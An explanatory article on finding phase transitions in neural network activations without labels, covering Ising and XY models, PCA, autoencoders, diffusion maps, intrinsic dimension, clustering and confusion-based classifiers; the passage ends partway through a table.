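# Finding behavioural phase transitions in neural network activations without labels

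## What is a phase transition, and what would count as one inside a neural network?

A phase transition is an abrupt qualitative change in the state of a system as some condition varies. Water turns to steam at its boiling point, and a piece of iron stops being a magnet above a certain temperature. Physicists call the different states phases and the quantity that varies, here temperature, the control parameter. For about a decade they have had statistical methods that locate a transition in raw data without prior knowledge of where the phases lie or which quantity distinguishes them.

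Neural networks, the programs behind today's language models, also seem to change abruptly. A skill can appear within a short stretch of training, or a model's answers can switch when one number in the question changes. Networks provide plenty of raw data, since processing a long text produces millions of intermediate numbers, called activations. It is an open question whether the physicists' methods can find a network's abrupt changes in its activations, and part of the difficulty is defining "phase transition" for a network. The term's meaning is clearest in a magnet.

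### The Ising model

The two-dimensional Ising model is a drastically simplified magnet and the usual test case for new methods. It consists of a square grid with a spin on every site, and each spin s takes the value +1 or −1. With no external magnetic field, the energy is

E = −J Σ sᵢsⱼ,

where the sum runs over pairs of nearest neighbours and J, the coupling, sets how strongly neighbours favour agreement. One complete assignment of values to all the spins is a configuration. At temperature T each configuration turns up with probability proportional to e^(−E/T). When T is small, low-energy configurations dominate and nearly all spins point the same way. When T is large, the energy hardly matters and the grid looks like noise.

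The magnetisation m, the average of all the spins, distinguishes the two regimes. Physicists call a low-dimensional quantity that does this an order parameter. On an infinite grid, m is exactly zero above the critical temperature, T = 2J/ln(1 + √2), or about 2.269 in units of J. Below it, the spins settle mostly up or mostly down, and C. N. Yang's 1952 formula gives the size of the magnetisation as [1 − sinh(2J/T)^(−4)]^(1/8). With J = 1, that is 0.91 at T = 2.0, 0.78 at 2.2 and 0.61 at 2.26, just below the critical temperature. As T rises to the critical temperature, the magnetisation falls continuously to zero, but the slope of the curve becomes infinite there.

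### Jumps, critical points and crossovers

*More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (Kadanoff, 2009) distinguishes two kinds of phase transition. In a first-order, or discontinuous, transition, a basic quantity such as density or magnetisation jumps. In a continuous transition, the change is sudden but gentler than a jump. The Ising model has both. At a fixed temperature below the critical value of 2.269, the magnetisation flips sign in one step as an external field is swept from positive to negative. With no external field, the magnetisation shrinks continuously as the temperature rises, reaching zero at the critical point.

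Strictly, though, neither happens in any grid that fits in a computer. Physicists define a transition as a singularity, a point where the free energy stops being a smooth function of temperature and field. The free energy comes from the logarithm of the sum of e^(−E/T) over all configurations. A grid of 40 by 40 spins has 2^1600 configurations, which is a huge but finite number. Each term in the sum is smooth and positive, so the sum is too, and its logarithm is therefore smooth. Only an infinite sum can produce a singularity. Kadanoff recounts that the chairman of a 1937 meeting put to a vote whether this sum could explain a sharp transition at all. In a later essay, *Theories of Matter*, Kadanoff (2010) states the general rule that a sharp transition needs some infinity in the system.

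In a finite system the transition is rounded, so the magnetisation changes steeply but smoothly from one value to the other, and the change gets steeper as the grid grows. A crossover is also a rapid, smooth change, and at any one size it can look just like a rounded transition, but it does not sharpen into a singularity however large the system becomes.

Physicists distinguish a phase transition from a crossover by changing the size of the system. They measure the susceptibility, which is how strongly the order parameter responds to a small push, and watch the height of its peak. According to *Critical point in the QCD phase diagram* (2015), a study of simulated quark matter, the peak grows in proportion to the volume at a first-order transition, grows as a smaller power of the volume at a second-order (continuous) one, and stays the same at a crossover. The study compares lattices 32 and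 48 sites wide. The larger has about 3.4 times the volume, so a first-order transition would have more than tripled the peak. The simulations showed no sign of a singularity, so the change counts as a crossover. *Lattice QCD* (2014), a review of such simulations, includes both outcomes, which a plot from one lattice could not have distinguished. The peak rises with volume across three lattice sizes in a simplified theory without quarks, but not when quarks are included at their physical masses.

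### What a network offers in place of spins

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers, the weights, which training sets bit by bit. Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, write one layer's work as an addition:

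new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output.

Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the vector into a score for every possible next token, then turns those scores into probabilities.

"Activations" here mostly means those residual-stream vectors. Pythia is a family of public language models that researchers often use to study training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) lists vectors of 768 numbers per token for the Pythia model with 160 million weights, 2,048 for the one with a billion and 4,096 for the one with 6.9 billion. Pythia's developers also published checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, up to step 143,000. The same study used 32 of them, including 20 from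 before step 10,000.

With that vocabulary the translation from physics goes roughly as follows.

| In the magnet | In the network |
|---|---|
| Spin configuration | Activation vector, or a generated text |
| Temperature | Training step, sampling temperature, a number in the prompt, context length, depth or steering strength |
| Several configurations at one temperature | Several input texts, or several outputs from one prompt |
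| Magnetisation | No standard counterpart; researchers construct one for each case |
| Number of spins | No standard counterpart; width, depth and text length are candidates |

The entries opposite temperature in the table change different parts of the system. Training step changes the weights. A number in the prompt and the context length (how much text precedes the point of interest) change only the input. Steering strength is the multiple of a fixed vector that a researcher adds to the activations at some layer. Since this changes the activations at that layer directly, the interesting part is how later layers and the output respond.

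Sampling temperature has the closest formal resemblance to temperature in physics. The probability of a token with score z is proportional to e^(z/T), so near T = 0 the model always picks its top choice, and at very high T it picks at random. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, liken the tokens to spins and the attention mechanism to the coupling between them. But sampling temperature is applied after the last layer, so it doesn't change the activations for a fixed text. It affects them only by changing which words the model writes.

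Depth is an even stranger control parameter, because it is a stage of the computation that nobody can set from outside. The vector at layer 10 is the vector at layer 9 plus an update. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore treat depth like time, as the dimension along which a document's representation moves, and keep training step as the control parameter.

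Their study is also a worked example of how to build an order parameter, or something close to one, from activations. For each document at each layer they compute two numbers. Let δ be the offset between the document's average token vector and the average over the other documents, and let C be the covariance of the token vectors inside the document. Then

u = |δ|² / √(tr C²) and d = (tr C)² / tr C²,

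where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The number u measures how far the document stands out from the others relative to its internal spread. The number d is the participation ratio, the effective number of directions along which its token vectors vary; if the variation spreads evenly over k directions, d equals k. In eight trained models, from five architecture families, the documents settled near u = 1.08 and d = 117. In most of 156 runs with random weights they drifted away, either towards collapse (large u, small d) or towards noise (small u, large d).

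Song and colleagues call the central region the working phase and its surroundings the drifting phase. A band between the two contains both kinds of network. The researchers suggest that the band is wide because real networks have few layers (between 28 and 48 in the models they measured), and they expect it to narrow in deeper ones. This prediction applies the physicist's size argument to depth instead of volume, and it is so far unconfirmed.

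### The looser definition, and what it costs

Language models are finite, so researchers who write about phase transitions in them mean something weaker than the strict physics definition, which requires an infinite system. Arnold and colleagues define a transition as a sudden shift in a system's qualitative behaviour as a control parameter varies. In practice, they look for parameter values at which the probability distribution over outputs changes quickly. This approach also covers the transitions physicists study, and it works for a single network of fixed size. Barez and colleagues use the term even more loosely, for qualitative shifts in behaviour or representations, without assuming that the shift is discontinuous.

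The main thing lost in moving from physics to a neural network is the ability to tell a transition from a crossover. A single network doesn't come in a series of sizes, so we can't check whether a peak grows with size. A model family such as Pythia is a partial substitute, since we can check whether a change gets sharper from the smallest model to the largest. It is a weak substitute because a bigger network is trained separately and may have learned different things, whereas a bigger grid of spins is just more of the same material.

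Whether a change looks sudden also depends on the scale of the axis. A change between training steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 143,000 would fill 0.7 per cent of a linear axis and look abrupt, but it would fill about 6 per cent of a logarithmic axis and look more gradual. This problem doesn't arise in an infinite magnet, because the singularity remains under any smooth relabelling of the temperature axis.

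The looser notion can still be useful, because a rapid crossover in a model's behaviour may matter as much to its users as a true singularity would. But a peak in a detector's output justifies a weaker claim in a neural network than in a magnet, where measurements at a series of system sizes can support it.

### Abruptness, content and behaviour

In the Ising model, the magnetisation shows that something changes abruptly at a temperature of 2.269, identifies what changes (the alignment of the spins), and is itself the property that someone holding the magnet would notice. In a network, detecting an abrupt change, identifying what changed, and finding a change in observable behaviour are separate tasks, but discussions of the subject often treat them as one.

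A detector that peaks at some checkpoint is evidence that the activations changed quickly around then, but the peak may not show which property changed. The model might have acquired a new mechanism, or all the vectors might have grown longer. A behavioural phase transition requires an abrupt change in the kind of output the network gives, and finding either of these changes would not establish that the output changed.

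Barez and colleagues give reasons to expect mismatches between internal and behavioural change in both directions. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to solve new ones. The mechanism behind the new skill grows gradually, while test performance jumps. The components that carry out an algorithm can also change during training while the algorithm itself persists, so a network can change internally with little visible change in its behaviour.

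### Why look for transitions automatically

The older way to find a transition is to guess the right quantity and plot it. Density works for boiling water. For less familiar systems, choosing the quantity is "considered an art", a phrase Arnold and colleagues borrow from the physics literature. They warn that hand-picked quantities can miss transitions in networks or create spurious ones. Researchers still dispute how many of the reported jumps in model ability come from the choice of metric.

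Even a sensible quantity to monitor, such as a magnet's magnetisation, can miss a phase transition. *Discovering Phase Transitions with Unsupervised Learning* (Wang, 2016) considers an Ising model in which exactly half the spins must point up, so the magnetisation is zero at every temperature. The model still has a transition at 2.269, the same temperature as without this constraint, below which the up spins and down spins separate into two large domains.

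Training loss, a language model's average error at predicting the next token, is an obvious metric to monitor, but it can also hide abrupt changes. One explanation that Barez and colleagues discuss is that a model learns many separate skills, each perhaps abruptly, but because some are needed more often in the data than others, the total loss still declines smoothly. A narrower metric, the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, can reveal a change by measuring how much the model gains from the extra context. This difference changes sharply in the same stretch of training in which induction heads form (attention components that continue a repeated sequence), while the overall loss shows only a small bump. But somebody first had to suspect that use of context was worth measuring. No such metric exists for a hazardous ability that nobody has thought of, and if abilities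 can appear between checkpoints, a clean evaluation of one checkpoint is little evidence about the next.

### What "without labels" means

Here, a label would be the phase a sample belongs to. Wang used no labels. He simulated 100 configurations at each of 14 temperatures from 1.6 to 2.9 and stacked them into a table of 1,400 rows, with one column per spin. He gave the algorithm only this table, without the temperatures, which he used afterwards to check the answer.

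Most methods are less strict. They use the value of the control parameter for each sample and lack only the location of the boundary. Arnold and colleagues, for example, compare the outputs on either side of a candidate value and repeat the comparison along the whole range. This approach suits networks because whoever loads a checkpoint knows which training step it comes from. Nobody labels the model as being in one phase before step 2,000, say, and in another after it.

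The phase diagram of Song and colleagues is a labelled result by this standard, because they drew its boundary from two clouds of points and knew from the start which came from trained models and which from untrained runs.

Even strictly unlabelled work depends on choices that carry information. Wang used temperatures on both sides of a critical point that physicists have known since 1944. With a network, researchers have to choose the layer, the input texts and the range of training steps, and they will miss any change that doesn't affect the activations they collect.

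## How do clustering and dimension reduction find a transition in unlabelled data?

A configuration of a 40 by 40 grid is a list of 1,600 numbers, so we can treat it as a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions. Configurations from many temperatures form a cloud of points, which may separate into clumps if the system has distinct phases. Dimension reduction replaces the 1,600 numbers with a few that keep as much of the cloud's shape as possible. Clustering sorts the points into groups.

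Wang reduced the dimension of the 1,400 unlabelled configurations described above, then clustered the results. He did not cluster the raw spins because groups in a space of 1,600 dimensions would offer little physical insight, and because most clustering algorithms need a measure of how similar two points are, which is ambiguous for spin configurations unless the user already knows something about the system.

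### Principal component analysis on the Ising model

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a cloud of points varies most. After subtracting the average of each column from the table X, it looks for the unit vector w that makes the sum of (x·w)² over all rows x as large as possible. It then looks for the best direction at right angles to w, and so on. These directions, the principal components, solve

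XᵀX w = λ w,

and λ divided by the sum of all the λs is the share of the total variance that lies along w.

Wang ran this on grids 20, 40 and 80 sites wide. In each case, one component had a far larger share of the variance than any other, and its weights were nearly equal at every site. Summing a configuration's spins with equal weights gives the magnetisation, apart from a constant factor. PCA had therefore recovered the order parameter without any information about which sites were neighbours.

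When Wang plotted the samples along the two leading components, the hot ones gathered around the origin and the cold ones formed a clump on either side, one with mostly up spins and the other with mostly down spins. Samples near the critical temperature spread widely in between. The two cold clumps belong to the same phase, and they merge if we ignore the sign of the magnetisation. A standard clustering algorithm can then divide the samples into two groups, and the samples' temperatures show where they pass from one group to the other.

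A short calculation shows why this works. Take N spins and the uniform direction w = (1, …, 1)/√N. The projection of a configuration on w is

(s₁ + … + s_N)/√N = √N m,

where m is the magnetisation. Up and down are equally likely, so the average projection is zero and the variance along w is N times the mean of m². Each spin is +1 or −1 and has a variance of 1, so the total variance is N. The uniform direction's share is therefore just the mean of m².

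For 100 independent spins, the mean of m² is 1/100, so the share is 0.01, the same as for any other direction. If m is always +0.9 or −0.9, the share is 0.81, and the remaining 0.19 is split among the other 99 directions. In a pool with equal numbers of both kinds of sample, the share is 0.41, about 70 times the average for the other directions.

The clumps in Wang's plots separate more cleanly as the grid grows, because the projections of the ordered samples sit at ±0.9√N while those of independent spins keep a standard deviation of 1 at any size. The ordered samples sit at ±9 for 100 spins and at ±72 for the 6,400 spins of Wang's largest grid. *Deep Learning of the Biswas-Chatterjee-Sen Model* (2025) finds the same scaling in a model of opinion formation on a grid L sites wide, where the low-noise samples cluster at +L and −L.

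### When the magnetisation cannot vary

In the Ising model with exactly half its spins up, the uniform direction has no variance, and Wang found four leading components instead of one. Their weights are waves that complete one cycle across the grid, with a sine and a cosine horizontally and another pair vertically. Below the critical temperature, the spins form two domains shaped like broad bands, which can run in either direction. The bands can also lie anywhere along the grid, so describing their position takes both a sine and a cosine.

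None of the four components works as an order parameter alone. Wang noticed that the plots were circular, with hot samples in the middle and cold ones around them, and so he squared the four projections and added them. The result is proportional to

S = (1/N²) Σ sᵢsⱼ [cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) + cos(φᵢ − φⱼ)],

where the sum runs over all pairs of sites and θ and φ are a site's column and row numbers times 2π/√N. This is a structure factor, a measure of how strongly the spins follow a wave of a given length. It is large at low temperatures and falls as the bands melt. Wang writes that he had not known which quantity would signal this transition. But PCA supplied only the four waves. The squaring and adding came from a person looking at a plot.

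*Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) helps explain both results. On a grid where every site is equivalent, the principal components correspond to Fourier modes, the waves into which any pattern can be decomposed, and each λ is related to the average squared strength of a wave. The magnetisation is the mode with infinite wavelength, and when a constraint removes it, the longest remaining waves take its place. PCA on such a grid therefore computes quantities that a physicist could have calculated directly. This explanation relies on the sites being interchangeable, so it doesn't carry over to data without that symmetry, such as an arbitrary data table.

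### Locating the transition and identifying its type

In *Discovering Phases, Phase Transitions and Crossovers through Unsupervised Machine Learning*, Hu, Singh and Scalettar (2017) repeated the Ising analysis with 10,000 configurations at each of 40 temperatures between 2.0 and 2.8. They then used the known temperatures to average the size of each component at each temperature. The first component's average follows the magnetisation curve, while the second's peaks near the transition, much as the susceptibility does. Extrapolating the position of this peak to an infinite grid gave a critical temperature of 2.278 ± 0.015, compared with the exact value of 2.269.

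They also tried to tell kinds of transition apart by the shape of the cloud of points. They tested this on the Blume-Capel model, an Ising model in which sites can also be empty (s = 0). It has a continuous transition in one range of temperatures and a first-order one in another. At the continuous transition the points spread out steadily from the origin, while at the first-order transition few points lay between the groups. In a third model, which has a crossover instead of a transition, the cloud drifted without splitting into branches.

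The missing branches are weaker evidence against a transition than they seem. Branches appear when a system settles into one of several equivalent ordered states, such as up or down, and some real transitions don't involve this. Hu and colleagues encountered one such transition in the XY model.

### Where PCA fails

The spins of the XY model are arrows that can point in any direction in a plane, with energy

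E = −J Σ cos(θᵢ − θⱼ)

over neighbouring pairs. In two dimensions this model has a transition at a temperature of about 0.8935 (in units of J), named the BKT transition after Berezinskii, Kosterlitz and Thouless. What changes there is the behaviour of vortices, points around which the arrows turn through a full circle. Below the transition each vortex is bound to an antivortex, which turns the opposite way, and above it the pairs come apart. No local quantity such as the magnetisation serves as an order parameter.

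PCA on the arrows' components returned two equally strong directions and a plot of concentric circles, with cold samples on the outside. The radius is the magnetisation of a finite sample, which changes near the transition, but nothing in the output represents vortices. Hu and colleagues then calculated the vortices and used them as the input, with +1 for a vortex and −1 for an antivortex. No component stood out, because the two kinds occur in equal numbers and cancel. A dominant component appeared only when they entered both as +1, and the plot then looked more like a crossover than a transition.

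PCA showed a related weakness on Hu and colleagues' model with a crossover. Each site in the model is +1, −1 or empty, and occupied sites avoid being neighbours, so cooling produces checkerboard patches in which every other site is empty and the occupied sites have random signs. PCA on the raw values found no dominant component, and samples from all temperatures mixed together. When Hu and colleagues squared the values, a dominant component appeared, but it measured the fraction of occupied sites, which falls from two thirds to below a half on cooling. The checkerboard pattern was the second component. It changes more in relative terms, but PCA ranks directions by absolute variance, which need not match what an observer would consider the important change.

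### Autoencoders

PCA can only form weighted sums, while an autoencoder, which is a neural network, can compress data in more complicated ways. An encoder network turns each configuration into a few numbers, called latent variables, and a decoder network approximately rebuilds the configuration from them. Training reduces the reconstruction error, the difference between the original and the rebuilt version. Since a few numbers cannot record every spin, the error is lowest when they store whatever most helps to predict all the spins, which for a magnet is the overall alignment. A variational autoencoder adds a term to the training objective that pushes the latent variables towards a standard bell-shaped distribution.

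In *Unsupervised learning of phase transitions*, Wetzel (2017) trained ordinary and variational autoencoders on 28 by 28 Ising grids at temperatures from 0 to 5. With a single latent variable, the variational autoencoder split the samples into three clusters, as PCA does, and the variable changed almost linearly with the magnetisation. The ordinary autoencoder was less accurate than the variational one, and PCA was slightly more accurate than both, which Wetzel attributes to PCA having fewer parameters to fit. For an antiferromagnet, where neighbouring spins tend to point in opposite directions, the latent variable followed the staggered magnetisation, which counts alternate sites with opposite signs.

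Wetzel also studied the XY model, but in three dimensions, on a cubic lattice with 14 sites per side. In three dimensions the model has an ordinary magnetic transition, at a temperature of 2.2017, so his autoencoder's success does not show whether an autoencoder can detect vortices. Two latent variables worked best, and the length of the vector they form followed the magnetisation.

Someone who doesn't know the order parameter can't check a latent variable against it, so Wetzel proposed the reconstruction error as a universal indicator of a transition. Ordered configurations are easier to reconstruct than disordered ones, and the average error rises steeply at the critical temperature. In *Attention to Order*, Özönder (2025) applied a similar idea to a small transformer. He hid 6 per cent of the spins in 80 by 80 Ising grids and trained a fresh network at each of 29 temperatures to fill them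 in. The training loss jumped between 2.2 and 2.3, where the transition occurs, but the pattern of attention between sites changed one temperature step too early, between 2.1 and 2.2. Both kinds of error measure how predictable the data are, which can also change quickly at a crossover. Wetzel based the claim of universality on the ferromagnet, the antiferromagnet and the three-dimensional XY model, all of which have true transitions.

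Özönder objects that nothing controls what an autoencoder's latent variables encode, so they aren't guaranteed to match an order parameter. Theory also doesn't determine how many latent variables to use, and Wetzel found the number by experiment.

### Diffusion maps

*Machine-Learning Detection of the Berezinskii-Kosterlitz-Thouless Transitions* (2025) reports that only a few unsupervised methods have succeeded on vortices. One is the diffusion map, which Rodriguez-Nieva and Scheurer applied to the two-dimensional XY model in *Identifying topological order via unsupervised machine learning* (2018).

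The method relies on winding numbers. A winding number counts the full turns that arrows make along a row of a grid whose edges join up. It is a whole number, and no smooth adjustment of the arrows can change it. Two configurations with the same winding number, such as a configuration and its rotated copy, can be as far apart in ordinary distance as two with different winding numbers, so clustering by distance cannot reliably separate configurations by winding number. However, a chain of small steps connects configurations that have the same winding number.

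A diffusion map tests for such chains. It first gives every pair of samples a similarity,

K(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|² / 2Nε),

which is close to 1 for near neighbours and almost 0 otherwise, with ε setting what counts as near. Dividing each row of K by its sum turns the similarities into probabilities for a random walk that hops from sample to sample. If the samples form n groups with no easy hops between them, a walk that starts in one group stays there, and the matrix of hopping probabilities has n eigenvalues very close to 1. Counting these gives the number of groups, which the user doesn't have to specify. The matching eigenvectors show which sample belongs to which group.

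Rodriguez-Nieva and Scheurer generated 500 configurations of a 32 by 32 grid for each of five combinations of horizontal and vertical winding numbers, then applied a diffusion map without giving it the labels. At temperatures of 0.3 and 0.6, the map had five eigenvalues near 1 and grouped every sample correctly. At 1.0, it had only one eigenvalue near 1, because free vortices let configurations change winding number and the groups are no longer well defined. They estimated the transition temperature as 0.90 ± 0.05 by comparing the spread among the five largest eigenvalues with the gap between them and the sixth.

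The algorithm received no labels, but its data set contained equal samples of five winding numbers, which researchers would not have prepared without already knowing about winding numbers. At low temperatures, ordinary sampling produces mostly configurations with no winding in either direction. *Unsupervised learning of topological phase transitions using the Calinski-Harabaz index* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020, a different group from the Wang of the Ising study) lists the winding numbers as prior knowledge that the method requires. It also reports a variant of the XY model in which the groups barely mix near the transition, so the two curves never cross and the method cannot locate the transition. The paper's own alternative scores how well separated the groups are, but the result depends on the width ε. On a 32 by 32 grid, it placed the transition at 0.93 over a middle range of widths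 and below 0.9 for narrower ones.

### Intrinsic dimension

All the methods so far produce a smaller description of the data. *Unsupervised learning universal critical behavior via the intrinsic dimension* (Mendes-Santos, Turkeshi and colleagues, 2020) measures only how many numbers such a description would need, which is the data's intrinsic dimension. Points on a circle have two coordinates but an intrinsic dimension of one. Three XY arrows at zero temperature all point the same way, so one angle describes them, but at very high temperature they need three angles.

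Their estimate uses the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the points are spread evenly in the immediate neighbourhood and the dimension is d, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the sphere that is centred on the point and passes through the second-nearest. The chance that it lies within half the radius is the ratio of the two volumes, 2^(−d), which is one half in one dimension and about one in a thousand in ten. In general, the chance that r₂/r₁ exceeds a value μ is μ^(−d), so plotting the logarithm of the fraction of points whose ratio exceeds μ against log μ gives a roughly straight line with slope −d.

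Mendes-Santos and colleagues computed d from 50,000 configurations at each temperature. It mostly rises with temperature, but it dips close to the critical point of both the Ising and the XY model. They argue that it dips because a few parameters can describe the collective behaviour at a critical point. At a strong first-order transition, d peaks instead, because samples of both phases occur together. Extrapolating the position of the minimum to infinite size gave a transition temperature of 0.909 ± 0.015 for the XY model, about one error bar above the accepted value. For the Ising model it gave 2.2784 ± 0.0002. This is within half a per cent of the exact value, but the difference is more than 40 times the quoted error, so the error bar leaves out some other source of inaccuracy. The XY result is more impressive because the calculation used raw arrows and no winding numbers.

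The number of samples this technique needs for an accurate value grows exponentially with d. Its formula also fails on identical configurations, which are common in a very cold Ising model. The estimate depends on scale too, just as a thin ribbon looks one-dimensional from a distance and two-dimensional close up. The number of samples sets the scale, so d can be compared across temperatures only if each has the same number of samples. In the XY model, the dip appeared only on grids more than about 30 sites wide.

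### Self-organising maps

A self-organising map, or Kohonen network, is a small grid of units, each holding a template with as many numbers as a sample. The unit whose template best matches a sample responds to it, and training moves that template and its neighbours on the grid a little closer to the sample. *A Kohonen network approach to phase transition detection* (2025) trains a 15 by 15 map on spin configurations, then calculates R(T), the fraction of units that respond to at least one configuration from temperature T. This fraction peaks or jumps at the transitions of five models, including Blume-Capel and XY. The signal persisted despite added noise and randomly flipped spins. *Self-organizing maps as a method for detecting phase transitions and phase identification* (2018) used an earlier version of this method, which counted the units that never respond. Their share drops sharply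 at the critical temperature.

R(T) is appealing because one number works for several kinds of transition and nobody has to interpret a component or a latent variable. For the same reason, it does not show what changed. Like intrinsic dimension, it is also sensitive to sample size, because more configurations at one temperature will normally activate more units.

### Clusters without phases

The most common clustering algorithm, k-means, starts with k centres, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. It returns k groups whatever the data look like. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues ran it with k = 2 on Ising samples at a temperature of 2.9, well inside the disordered phase, it split a single cloud of points in two.

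Gradual change is the more dangerous case. Suppose a measured quantity rises steadily from 0 to 10 as the control parameter increases, with no transition. With k = 2, the algorithm cuts the data at 5, and the two groups account for 75 per cent of the variance, which looks like a strong result. If the sweep continues until the quantity reaches 20, the cut moves to 10. A boundary between well-separated phases would stay where it was, so repeating the analysis over a different range is a simple check.

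Another remedy is to measure how good the clusters are and track that score as the control parameter changes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues use the ratio of the spread between groups to the spread within them. On a 64 by 64 Ising grid, this ratio changed sharply at a temperature of about 2.30, close to 2.295, where the specific heat of a grid that size peaks. They noticed that the clusters also depend on how the simulation generates its samples, even though the physics is the same. A simulation that flips one spin at a time tends to stay in whichever of the two low-temperature states it started in, so the plot shows one clump, while one that flips whole blocks of spins visits both states and shows two.

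### What the user supplies

The user's choices can determine what these algorithms find. One choice is the representation, meaning which numbers describe a sample. Hu and colleagues saw one kind of change only after squaring the spins, and another only after ignoring the sign of the vortices. In both cases they knew what to look for. They suggest routinely trying several powers of the raw variables, which would have produced the squared spins but not the vortices, since those have to be calculated from groups of neighbouring arrows.

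The user must also choose how to measure the distance between samples. Mendes-Santos and colleagues count differing spins in the Ising model. In the XY model, they use the straight-line distance between arrow tips, so that angles just above 0 and just below 360 degrees count as close. They based the Ising choice on the form of the energy, but someone with an unfamiliar data set would not have that information. Diffusion maps also require the user to choose the width ε.

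The number of clusters can matter just as much. *Unsupervised Learning of Quantum Phase Transitions for Bose-Hubbard lattice systems* (2026), a study of models of atoms on a lattice, used PCA followed by k-means with k = 3 as a baseline, and the result did not match the expected phase diagram. Its main method, a diffusion map, doesn't need the number of clusters in advance.

Researchers can guard against a bad choice of method by applying several to the same data, as *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter* (2026) does with five detectors. The review *Machine learning applications in cold atom quantum simulators* (2025) describes an experiment on the Haldane model, which has topological phases, where each unsupervised method worked poorly alone but together they recovered the phase diagram.

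Combining methods also requires more decisions. In *Deep Learning of Phase Transitions for Bilinear-Biquadratic Spin-1 Chains from Correlation Aspects* (2026), the input is a matrix of correlations between quantum spins instead of the spins themselves. An autoencoder compresses this matrix, PCA reduces it further, and k-means forms the groups. The silhouette score, which compares a point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group, is then used to select samples well inside each phase. A classifier trained on those samples locates the boundary more precisely. The cut-off for "well inside" is 95 per cent, which the paper calls an empirical prescription.

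## How can a classifier find a transition when nobody has labelled the phases?

A classifier uses the control parameter from the start, whereas PCA and clustering don't use it, and the researcher brings it in only at the end to see where the groups change. A classifier is a program, here usually a small neural network, that learns from labelled examples to predict the labels of new ones. Ideally, the labels would be "below the transition" and "above the transition", but nobody can assign them before locating the transition. Physicists work around this problem in three ways. They label only the samples whose phase is hardly in doubt, try many guessed boundaries and compare the results, or train the network to predict the control parameter instead of the phase.

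### Labelling the extremes

A magnet is certain to be ordered at a very low temperature and disordered at a very high one, so a researcher can label samples from the two ends of the range, train a classifier on them, and run it on the samples in between. The classifier gives each sample a probability of being ordered. The average probability falls from about 1 to about 0 as the temperature rises, and the researcher takes the temperature where it crosses one half as the estimate of the transition.

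Carrasquilla and Melko (2016), in *Machine learning phases of matter*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units to sort raw Ising spin configurations by phase, using the known critical temperature to label the training samples. The network correctly classified about 94 per cent of test configurations on a 10 by 10 grid and up to 99 per cent on a 40 by 40 grid. A later review, *Phase Transition Study meets Machine Learning* (2023), gives the crossing point extrapolated to an infinite grid as 2.266 ± 0.002, compared with the exact value of 2.269. This agreement shows that a network can reproduce a boundary contained in its labels, which is easier than finding one without them.

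Carrasquilla and Melko then tried a harder test. Without retraining the network, they ran it on an Ising model with a triangular grid, which has a different critical temperature of 3.641. The outputs crossed at 3.636. This worked without any information about either lattice because the network's hidden units had come to follow the magnetisation almost linearly. They also built a network by hand with just three hidden units, which compares the magnetisation with a fixed threshold, and it gave an estimate of 3.634.

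Carrasquilla and Melko trained on true extremes in two models that have no magnetisation to follow. One was an Ising gauge theory, in which the energy depends on the product of the four spins around each small square of the grid. Their original network did no better than guessing. A convolutional network, which slides small filters across the grid, trained on samples at zero and infinite temperature and then classified all 10,000 test configurations correctly. By altering the test configurations, they found that this network relied only on the local rule for each square and did not use the extended loops that make this phase interesting to physicists. A classifier trained on extremes learns whatever separates them most easily, which may not be what defines the phase.

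*Minimalist Neural Networks training for phase classification in diluted-Ising models* (2023) trains a network on idealised patterns instead of simulated samples. The patterns include all spins up, all spins down and pure noise, with stripes and chequerboards as alternatives. On simulated Ising configurations, the network gave almost no weight to the stripes and chequerboards, and the probabilities it assigned to the ordered and disordered phases crossed at a temperature of about 2.325. This is 2.5 per cent above the true transition temperature, but the network's training set included no configurations from near the transition.

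This approach can suggest a transition where there is none, because an average output that starts near 1 and ends near 0 has to pass one half somewhere. Corte, Acevedo and colleagues (2020) studied models with and without a transition in *Exploring neural network training strategies to determine phase transitions*. On a honeycomb grid with a transition at 1.519, they trained on temperatures below 1.22 and above 1.82, and the outputs crossed one half just above the transition temperature. They also studied a triangular grid on which neighbouring spins prefer to be opposite. Three spins that are all neighbours can't all be opposite to one another, so this model stays disordered at every temperature. Its specific heat (the energy needed to warm it by one degree) still peaks, and they trained networks on temperatures either side of that peak. A convolutional network's outputs crossed one half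 near the peak, while a simpler network's crossed at a lower temperature. Corte and colleagues were looking for the specific heat peak and did not claim a transition, but someone who didn't know the model could have mistaken either crossing for one.

### Learning by confusion

Van Nieuwenburg, Liu and Huber (2016), in *Learning phase transitions by confusion*, proposed a method that doesn't require anyone to know what the extremes look like. It assumes only that a transition lies somewhere in the range.

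1. Choose a trial boundary c′.
2. Label every sample below c′ as 0 and every sample above it as 1.
3. Train a new classifier on these labels and record its accuracy.
4. Repeat for other values of c′ and plot the accuracy against c′.

Suppose the samples are spread evenly over a parameter range from 0 to 1, with a true boundary at 0.5, and look alike within a phase but different between phases. If the trial boundary is 0.5, the labels match the phases and the classifier can be right every time. If it is 0.25, the samples between 0.25 and 0.5 are labelled 1 but look just like those below 0.25, which are labelled 0. Each of these two groups is a quarter of the data, so whichever label the classifier chooses for the lower phase, it gets a quarter of all samples wrong and its accuracy is 0.75.

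If the trial boundary is 0.4, the first phase has four samples labelled 0 for every one labelled 1. The classifier predicts the majority label and gets only a tenth of the data wrong. At a trial boundary of 0 or 1, every sample has the same label, so the accuracy is trivially 1. Plotted against the trial boundary, accuracy forms a W with its middle peak at the true boundary.

If there is no transition and all the samples look alike, the classifier can only choose the more common label. Its accuracy is c′ or 1 − c′, whichever is larger, and the curve is a V with a minimum of 0.5 in the middle.

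| Trial boundary | Accuracy, transition at 0.5 | Accuracy, no transition |
|---|---|---|
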